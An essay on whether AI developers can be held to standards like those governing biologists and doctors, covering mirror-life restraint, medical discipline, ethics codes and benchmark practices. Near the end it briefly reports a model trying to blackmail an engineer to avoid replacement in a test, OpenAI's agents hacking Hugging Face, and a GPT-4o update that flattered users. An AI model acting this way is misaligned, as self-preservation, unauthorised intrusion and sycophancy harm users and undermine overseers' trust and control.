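In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that research aimed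 at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted and that funders refuse to fund it. They wanted work to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

Some of the scientists who agreed to hold back were giving up their own goal, including recipients of a 2019 National Science Foundation grant to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reported that by July 2026, no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism.

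Funders have had a more mixed response. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found that several American funders have confirmed they won't pay for such work. One of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, published a notice explaining why. The *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's main public funder, lists work towards mirror organisms as risky but promises to fund research that has "appropriate risk mitigations in place". Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* likewise requires risk assessments without ruling the work out. Reviewers at either funder might well reject a proposal to build a mirror bacterium, but neither policy requires them to.

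A committee at UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has recommended a global moratorium. As of February 2026, Ireland saw no sign of one. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe told him that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough. Many changed their minds after her team took them through scenarios of how things could go wrong. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has convened an international group, including several Chinese scientists, to recommend policies.

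Scientists find it harder to agree about the steps towards a mirror cell. They disagree, for example, about whether anyone should make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It would be useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that it is a mistake to "draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because crossing it even slightly would then be dangerous. *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that almost all scientists in the field want further research to stop, but that the Chinese scientist who leads the field does not. If so, that is a serious gap, because one strong laboratory could do much of the work alone in such a small field.

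Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. The chemist David Perrin argues that several common antibiotics should still work on them and that the evidence for immune evasion is weak. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete badly and probably not survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). They may be right, but few people need mirror bacteria for anything, so unnecessary caution would do little harm.

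### When restraint has held

These cases suggest five conditions that make restraint easier.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Edited pregnancies | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes, a small group of laboratories | No, the tools are cheap and widespread | Yes, for now |
| A shared funder | Largely, NIH in the United States | No | Partly, but funders' policies differ |
| Visible work | Mostly, through grants and papers | No, He worked in secret | Mostly, through grants and papers |
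| A pause with an end | Yes, a meeting within months | No agreed end | No, unless new evidence is reassuring |
| Little money at stake | Yes, at first | Less and less | Yes, for now |
| Result | No known breach of the pause | Broken in 2018 | Holding so far |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The mirror life case suggests that a pause can last without an end date when people don't much want what they are giving up. The same scientists might find it harder to hold back if there were a market for it. John Glass, who also co-wrote the warning, told Noema for *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life safely and asking everyone to trust it.

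### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI at Asilomar. The conference led to the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 statements with more than 5,700 signatures. The "Race Avoidance" principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that AI systems that can improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

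The organisers borrowed the name of the 1975 meeting, but no funder required anyone to follow their principles. The biologists had specified which experiments they would postpone and which precautions they would take, and NIH, which funded most of their work, then wrote these into the terms of its grants. The AI principles did not specify any experiment to postpone, so a company could endorse the "Race Avoidance" principle and keep racing without anyone being able to show that it had broken a rule.

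California's legislature listed all 23 Asilomar AI Principles in a 2023 resolution, *California ACR 96*, which put no duties on companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk both signed the principles, and their companies now compete to build the most capable models.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it, but no leading developer paused in response. Elon Musk signed the letter and also incorporated xAI, his own AI company, that March. In 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

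### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first condition. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies can do it, probably fewer than the laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974. But some are in China and others in the United States, so an agreement would have to cover two governments that distrust each other.

AI developers have no shared funder. NIH could be strict because it did not need any particular experiment to succeed, whereas an AI company's investors and customers want the next model. Biology funders have explicitly recognised their influence. In NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), they commit to reviewing the safety of projects before funding them and to checking on the researchers afterwards. Nvidia makes more money when AI developers train more, so it has less reason than a biology funder to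 use its supply of chips to restrain them.

AI development is also hard to monitor. A biologist who applies for a grant has to tell the funder what she plans to do, but AI companies train their models in private, and outsiders often learn little about a model until its release. If the companies agreed to a pause, each would have to worry that a rival was secretly continuing, and so would have a reason to continue too.

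It is also unclear how an AI pause would end. The biologists could go back to work in 1975 because they had air locks, weakened bacteria and a rough idea of which experiments needed them. NIH could then relax the rules as evidence came in. AI researchers have not agreed on precautions that would make it safe to resume, although some companies have promised to stop at danger thresholds they set themselves.

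The biggest difference between mirror life and AI is money. Oehm points out that mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful, so a company can give them up and still sell drugs made from mirror molecules, which are useful and not very dangerous. AI developers can't separate useful work from dangerous work so easily. A model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to both the defenders and the attackers of a computer network. Some companies have voluntarily delayed models, but an agreement to hold back the most dangerous research would often mean holding back the product that funds the rest of a company's work.

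## What lets a profession discipline its members

NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA because scientists needed its money. A medical board has power over doctors because practising medicine without a licence is illegal. It doesn't fund them, and in California their licence fees fund the board.

Medicine is the best-known case of professional self-regulation, in which the members of an occupation decide who can enter it, set its standards and discipline one another, usually under legal powers. People who want a code for AI developers often cite medicine as the model, so it matters how well medicine regulates itself.

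### How doctors lose their licences

Doctors have to finish medical school, pass licensing exams and train under supervision, for 36 months in California. They owe each patient a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to put the patient's interests first. Each state also has a law that defines unprofessional conduct. *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, lists neglecting a patient, falling short of the accepted standard of care and keeping inadequate records as common examples.

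A state medical board can investigate a complaint, hold a hearing and impose a penalty, ranging from a fine or extra training to loss of the licence. Doctors have a right to due process, but the board can suspend them at once if patients are in immediate danger. When one state disciplines a doctor, the Federation of State Medical Boards sends an alert within 24 hours to any other state where that doctor holds a licence. Hospitals must also look up new doctors in a national data bank of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments. A doctor who loses a licence in one state therefore can't easily start again in another.

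The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) shows that few complaints lead to discipline. The board has seats for eight doctors and seven members of the public, and oversees about 155,000 licensed doctors. In the year to June 2025 it received 9,707 complaints and sent 1,012 to investigators. It closed most of the others, often because it had no jurisdiction, found too little evidence or saw no violation. Prosecutors filed 239 formal accusations. By the end of the year, 38 doctors had lost their licences and 88 had surrendered them while facing discipline, a combined total of about one in every 1,200 doctors. Another 122 were on new terms of probation and 98 had received public reprimands. The average times for the stages of a serious case add up to more than three years.

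Only 109 of the complaints came from other licence-holders or professional societies, while 6,265 came from the public. Some doctors may have complained anonymously, and hospitals and insurers have to report certain problems by law. Even so, the profession mostly learns about bad doctors from their patients. Fewer people are in a position to report AI developers, since a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never find out that one was used, let alone who built it.

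The national figures are similarly low. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook counted the actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking, suspending or restricting a licence. Their report is for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tougher discipline, but the data come from the national data bank. Boards took 1,196 such actions in 2023 and averaged 0.81 a year per 1,000 licensed doctors over 2021–23. The rate was 1.82 in Ohio and 0.17 in neighbouring Indiana.

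Most of the elevenfold gap between Ohio and Indiana probably reflects how hard the boards try, since the quality of doctors surely doesn't differ that much between the two states. Oshel and Steinbrook admit that nobody knows what rate of discipline would be high enough to protect patients. A low rate could mean that the threat of losing a licence keeps doctors careful, or that boards miss a lot. A federal study they cite found that care harmed 13.5% of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008, and that 44% of the harmful events were preventable. Some of this harm involved substandard care, though most of it was not misconduct.

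### When the board is slow or uninformed

Christopher Duntsch was a neurosurgeon in the Dallas area. By the time Texas revoked his licence in 2013, his botched operations had left two patients dead and four paralysed, according to *Texas doctor's patients end up maimed, dead*, a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. The Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reported that half a dozen doctors and lawyers had begged the state medical board and his hospitals to act over 2012 and 2013. The board took more than a year to stop him, and he kept operating in the meantime.

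A jury later convicted Duntsch, and he became the first American doctor to receive a life sentence for his practice of medicine, according to ProPublica's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal*. His colleagues had warned the board about him, as members of a profession are expected to do. The board had the legal power to suspend him but used it too late.

Harold Shipman, a British family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients. The public inquiry criticised the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, for focusing too much on being fair to doctors. It also condemned a culture in which doctors were unwilling to report each other. But The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* notes that the inquiry cleared the council of direct blame, because it never had enough information to discover the murders. The council later reformed its procedures, largely in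 response to the inquiry, according to the Gosport Independent Panel, which examined deaths at an English hospital.

A licensing board for AI engineers could fail in both of these ways. It would probably have even less information than the General Medical Council did, because the relevant evidence would be on a company's private servers.

### Why Mittelstadt thinks principles are not enough

By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI. Many of the lists resembled the principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this resemblance is no reason for optimism. He thinks principles have influenced doctors because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: a common aim with matching duties, a professional history, proven ways of turning principles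 into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Without these, companies can agree on the principles and still behave badly.

His argument covers AI development in general, from facial recognition to insurance software. Frontier AI developers are a small and unusual part of that field, and conditions have changed since 2019, so his premises need checking against these companies as they are now.

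Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient better, and the law requires doctors to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer has nobody in the patient's position. When a firm sells sentencing software to a court, for example, its customer is the court, not the defendant. Mittelstadt adds that companies and their staff owe their main duties to shareholders.

Some frontier developers are less bound to put shareholders first than most firms were in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. The directors don't owe this duty to the people who most need it, so a member of the public can't sue Anthropic's directors for weighing the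 public benefit too lightly, the way a patient can sue a negligent doctor.

The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has revised it many times since, often after scandals, and it is now a detailed guide to particular situations. Computing codes are short and general by comparison, and Mittelstadt doubts that anyone could easily improve them. AI developers also work in large teams, so investigators can rarely trace a harmful result to one person's decision.

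Frontier companies might find it easier to develop shared standards, since there are only a few of them and they build similar products. They have had scandals of their own, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. So far, though, the response has mostly been company policies and a White House accord, neither of which gives an engineer a personal duty that she would still have after changing jobs.

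Doctors have hospital ethics committees, professional bodies and a long record of past cases to help them decide what "do no harm" requires in a given situation. AI developers mostly have to work out for themselves what their principles require. "Fairness", for instance, has several reasonable meanings that conflict, so two firms that both promise to be fair may build quite different systems. Mittelstadt calls agreement on such abstract principles a compromise that hides real disagreement. He also points out that a specific rule derived from a shared principle needs its own justification, because the consensus was only about the principle.

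The most dated of Mittelstadt's premises is that AI has no proven methods. Frontier developers now test their models for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and an engineer can tell whether a colleague has run such a test. But these tests are not yet proven. Developers choose their own and have only a few years of experience with them, whereas medicine has tested and revised its methods for generations.

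**Accountability.** Doctors answer to malpractice courts, licensing boards and hospital committees. Software engineers need no licence in most countries, and in 2019 few laws dealt specifically with AI. Laws such as the EU's AI Act now put duties on companies, but individual engineers still lack the kind of oversight doctors face. An engineer who hides an alarming test result might be fired, but no licensing board can stop her from working for a competitor the following week.

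Mittelstadt's modest conclusion, that principles alone are not enough, still holds after this check. AI companies now have more than principles. The biggest remaining difference from medicine is that nobody outside an AI company can end the career of someone who works there.

### An experiment with the ACM code

That difference would matter less if a code could work without enforcement. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture rested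 on strong ethical standards.

The participants then considered 11 short dilemmas. Most came from questions that programmers had posted online, about matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to either students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 vignettes. One vignette resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

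The experiment has several limits. It measured what people said they would do, and gave them only two actions to choose from. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also just read about the importance of ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general reminder to behave well. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies of codes in other fields found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

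None of the participants faced a penalty for ignoring the code, so the experiment didn't test whether an enforced code would work. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites suggests that it might. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes helped when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

In the 2018 experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story agreed to write the cheating software. This side result may be more useful than the main one to anyone who trains engineers. The researchers didn't control which students knew the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits with how medicine teaches ethics, where students probably remember Nuremberg and Tuskegee better than a list of principles.

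### What the ACM and IEEE can do

The ACM's harshest penalty is expulsion, and it has wide discretion over which cases to take. Its chief executive and ethics chair can decline a complaint if another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in the matter. An AI company would often have such an interest if its employee had broken the code at work. The ACM forbids retaliation against people who complain in good faith, but it can enforce this only against its own members.

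ACM's procedure also keeps cases largely confidential, although the society may announce the outcome to its members. Some people want ACM to say more about the violations it finds, according to its magazine, Communications of the ACM. They have a point, because an employer that never hears about a violation can't take it into account. A member who loses a case can appeal to a committee, but only with new material or other substantive information that might change the decision.

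The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), another very large society, has similar powers. Its bylaws (IEEE, 2022) allow it to expel, suspend or censure members, or take away their membership grade. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced that the society had suspended a senior member for five years for breaking its code of ethics. The notice named him, which is a penalty in itself, and listed his current affiliation as a university in New York, so he apparently still had an academic post.

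### A licence as protection for engineers

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development and why we have to solve it*, accept most of Mittelstadt's diagnosis, but they think a professional code could serve a different purpose, protecting engineers from their employers.

Strümke and colleagues ask the reader to imagine developers who discover that their company's hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing it might make the product perform worse. When the developers tell their managers, the managers are indifferent and hint that the developers could be replaced. Society would be better off if every developer refused to continue, but one who refuses alone loses a job and changes nothing, because somebody else will finish the work. Strümke and colleagues say that developers at conferences have often asked them whether to take that risk.

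Their solution is a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. National societies would keep registers of developers and write a binding code, and a developer who broke it could lose the licence. A manager who wanted the discriminatory tool finished would then have trouble finding anyone to do it, since every qualified replacement would be under the same code. This would make it safer for an engineer to refuse an order. On this view, companies that want to behave well would benefit too, because less scrupulous rivals would also struggle to hire people to build such tools.

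This is a good argument, but it depends on the licence covering nearly everyone who could do the work. Companies can hire in countries that don't require one, and they may also be able to give the task to an AI agent, which has no licence to lose. Strümke and colleagues foresee other problems, including deciding who counts as an AI developer, rival societies with different codes, and large technology companies gaining influence over what the codes say. They answer that we should change these conditions rather than give up. That is fair, but it leaves open how a government could change them.

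A code can protect engineers only if it clearly forbids what the employer wants. A rule against falsifying test results would protect them, but the softer rules about restraint would not, because the company could easily find a licensed engineer who sincerely judged the risks acceptable. A licence would therefore protect honesty much better than it would enforce restraint.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

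In 2019, Mittelstadt also recommended licensing AI developers. He found it odd that society licenses professionals such as doctors but not the people who build systems to replace them. To make licensing manageable, he suggested starting with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Chinmayi Sharma similarly proposed turning AI engineering into a licensed profession in 2025, and she was still arguing for it in 2026.

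The American attempt to license software engineers is a discouraging precedent. The council that writes the country's engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after 2019 because only 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one. Even in older branches of engineering, many states exempt people who work for manufacturers from licensing, on the theory that the company is responsible for its products. A law that licensed AI engineers but kept this exemption would exempt almost everyone at a frontier developer.

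### Norms without a licence

The political philosopher Rob Reich hopes AI researchers can get some of the benefits of a profession without waiting for a licence. In a 2022 interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich*, he compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" with new powers and poor judgement. He contrasted it with gene editing, where other scientists shunned He Jiankui, conferences disinvited him and journals would not publish his work. Reich doubted that most people could name an AI scientist whose colleagues had cast them out over a model they built.

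Reich wants a code for the whole field because a single company's code doesn't stop bad practices elsewhere. If one developer refuses to build a system that predicts criminality from faces but another builds it, the public is no safer. He also wants prominent AI scientists to speak up for shared norms, as the biochemist Jennifer Doudna did for gene editing, and outside auditors to check what companies do.

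Shunning may deter a scientist who wants prizes and invitations, but it came too late to prevent the birth of the gene-edited children, and it would have less effect on someone whose employer and investors still approve of the work. Shunning also requires broad agreement about what is out of bounds. Biologists broadly agreed in 2018 that starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos was out of bounds, but AI researchers have no similar agreement about training more capable models, which some consider reckless and others consider their life's work.

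Reich's most practical example is Stanford's AI institute, HAI, which requires projects that apply for its grants to go through an ethics review by a panel from several disciplines. HAI can require this because it funds the projects, just as NIH could require containment because it was the funder. Reich thought the method could spread to industry, but a company that reviewed its own projects would be deciding whether to withhold money from itself.

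### Blaming engineers for what companies decide

A professional code, with or without a licence, puts responsibility on individuals. Mittelstadt objects that this conveniently directs attention to unethical people and away from unethical organisations and business models. Someone might follow the code while working on a product that should not exist.

McNamara and colleagues recount, for example, that some Volkswagen engineers objected to the company's cheating software but told management rather than the authorities. A binding code might have required them to refuse to work on the software, and perhaps to report it. But the engineers did not set the company's goals, so disciplining a few of them would have been a poor substitute for making the company pay. By 2017 the scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion.

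The objection is a strong reason not to rely on professional codes alone, but a weaker one against having them. In medicine, regulators oversee both hospitals and doctors. Rules for companies and rules for individual professionals also support each other. An engineer with a duty to report a falsified safety test can provide useful evidence against her company, provided that some authority can act on the report and the law protects her from retaliation.

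The employer matters more in frontier AI than in most of medicine. A surgeon can do terrible harm alone, as Duntsch did, but training a frontier model takes a large team and a budget that only executives can approve. Supervising a handful of companies would also be easier than licensing everyone who works for them.

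## Which research standards reach AI companies, and how they have behaved

AI companies can avoid most of the bodies that enforce research standards on scientists. They can train a chatbot without a federal health grant, so they don't have to accept the conduct rules that come with one. Journals can enforce standards by retracting papers, but this doesn't affect a company that chooses not to write papers about its work.

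| Enforcer | When it has power over an AI company | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal misconduct offices | When the company seeks or receives research grants | Cut off funding |
| Ethics boards | When a study has federal money or a university partner, or tests a drug | Stop the study |
| Journals and conferences | When the company submits a paper | Reject or retract it |
| The employer | Always, but the employer is the company itself | Dismiss the scientist |
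| Outside readers and testers | When the company publishes its work or releases the model | Criticise it |
| Courts and consumer regulators | When the company deceives customers or investors | Impose fines, damages or, for fraud, prison |

The law on deception leaves out much of what scientists mean by honesty. A company that advertises its best score may be doing ordinary marketing, even though a scientist who ran an experiment ten times and reported only the best run would be breaking the norms of science.

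### What a conference can refuse

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, including the yearly NeurIPS meeting, one of the most prestigious. The NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should give enough information for others to reproduce their results and provide safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. For many other dangers, authors only have to "consider" whether their work could cause harm, so the code is about as weak as ALLEA's in requiring restraint.

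NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and effects on society. It rejects papers without one, but authors can answer "no" to a question if they justify it.

Reviewers who are worried about a paper can flag it for a separate ethics review. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) described this as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". The ethics reviewers suggest changes, and the main committee rejects a paper on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. After past rejections of this kind, the committee invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

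The conference also has harsher penalties: it can revoke a paper's publication, impose sanctions at future meetings, and report the authors to other conferences and to their employer. A professor would dread being reported to the university, but a company scientist has less to fear if the managers who receive the report had approved the paper.

A conference can enforce these standards only on companies that want to present there. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020 and won a best paper award. The paper gave the model's size and described its training data. In 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 in its own technical report and withheld both details, citing competition and safety. NeurIPS could not object because OpenAI had not submitted the report to the conference.

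John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, has measured how much AI start-ups publish. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that his team examined all 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025, and counted the papers and preprints on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers. In 2015, Ioannidis was the first to point out publicly that Theranos had no peer-reviewed research.

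His count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies announce their results. It also leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are publicly traded and publish a lot. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argued that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its results. That is a sensible test, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report fails it. DeepSeek came closer to passing it with its R1 model, releasing the weights in January 2025 and publishing a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* that September.

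AI companies have a commercial reason to publish less. The AI researcher Nur Ahmed pointed out that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies usually gain little from publishing. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and patented parts of it, but its rivals built products on it without paying.

### The best of 27 attempts

Companies also publish scores on public tests, and the easiest way to mislead with them is to leave some scores out. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry statistical model, in which one AI model's chance of beating another depends on the gap between their scores.

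*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so luck pushes it up or down. If a company tests several versions of a model, the best of their scores is on average higher than the score of any single version. For example, if luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score from 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

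Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company can submit repeatedly and keep the luckiest result.

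LMArena made a stronger argument about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena noted that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit private versions. Neither side was neutral, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and LMArena was defending its own product.

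Even if LMArena is right about the numbers, Meta knew how many versions it had tried and readers of the ranking did not. Drug companies used to publish their favourable trials and withhold the others, until journals and governments made them register trials in advance. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar rule for the Arena, under which every submitted score would be published permanently. LMArena chose a milder remedy. If a company has tested more than ten versions at once, the winner's score will count as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

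### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena with a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released to the public. It had customised the version it submitted, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The site then tested the public version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

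Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the site did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But a developer choosing a model from the ranking could not have known that the score belonged to a different version. If a scientist with a federal grant tested one compound and reported the results as those of another, their university would probably open a falsification inquiry.

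Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had played almost no part in the project and was leaving to start his own AI company, so he was neither a first-hand nor a neutral witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. If so, the chief executive penalized a whole department without any public finding about who had done what.

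### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark (Fortune, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

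Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's funding either. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch had made a mistake and "should have negotiated harder" for openness. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch was therefore responsible for much of what the mathematicians didn't know, although OpenAI was responsible for the public silence about its funding.

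There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch said the company had verbally agreed not to. But anyone judging the 25% score needed to know that OpenAI had access to most of the answers. When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power in December, so the lower score doesn't show cheating. The gap is still a reason for readers to want a test that the developer neither owns nor runs.

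### Findings that companies delayed or blocked

The evidence that companies suppress research is weaker, because much of it comes from people who left on bad terms or spoke anonymously. In December 2025, WIRED reported that an economics researcher had quit OpenAI because he thought its economic research was turning into advocacy. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarised insiders' allegations that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings, such as one that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

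OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world, not only studying it. That is reasonable for a business, but at a university it would be a poor excuse for withholding a sound result. ALLEA lists withholding results without justification as an unacceptable practice.

Google DeepMind has delayed papers for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff also said it had blocked a paper on security flaws in ChatGPT, although a person close to the company denied that it blocks such papers. An embargo is much less troubling than never publishing an awkward result, since other scientists eventually see the work.

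Companies have also tried to control what outsiders publish about them. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators published because they feared that the findings could expose trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information. The worry about secrets is genuine, since evaluators often see unreleased models. But a company could protect its secrets by removing specific details, and a right to approve the whole report also lets it block findings that are merely embarrassing.

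### Experiments on users

Facebook's 2012 emotional contagion study became the standard example of a company experimenting on people without asking them. When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, they used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. The effects were tiny, as small as a thousandth of a standard deviation, so the experiment probably did little harm. But the researchers counted users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. Few people read such policies, and nothing in this one suggested the experiment. After the outcry in 2014, Facebook set up an internal panel to review sensitive research.

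AI companies run comparable experiments whenever they show different versions of a chatbot to different users and compare the reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model this way. The users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The chatbot flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published an account of its mistakes. No ethics board had to approve the test, because OpenAI was developing a product with its own money.

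OpenAI followed academic rules when it worked with academics. In a study with the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, nearly 1,000 people agreed to use ChatGPT for four weeks. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. They found that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The finding was unflattering to ChatGPT, although it was only a correlation, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

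A company also doesn't need a university partner to study people and publish the results at a major conference. NeurIPS requires authors to follow their own institution's procedure for research with human participants. If the institution has none, they can use an equivalent informal process, such as an internal ethics review. This is practical for small start-ups, but it allows a large AI company to approve its own experiments.

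### Bad news that companies published

Some companies have published results that make them look bad. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, meaning it behaved more as a safe model should. Anthropic markets itself as the safety-minded developer and could have withheld this result. Earlier that year, it had launched Claude Opus 4 with a report that the model, in a fictional test scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

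OpenAI published a report in August 2026 on how its models had hacked Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The admission is less impressive than Anthropic's because the hack was already public and Hugging Face could have given its own account.

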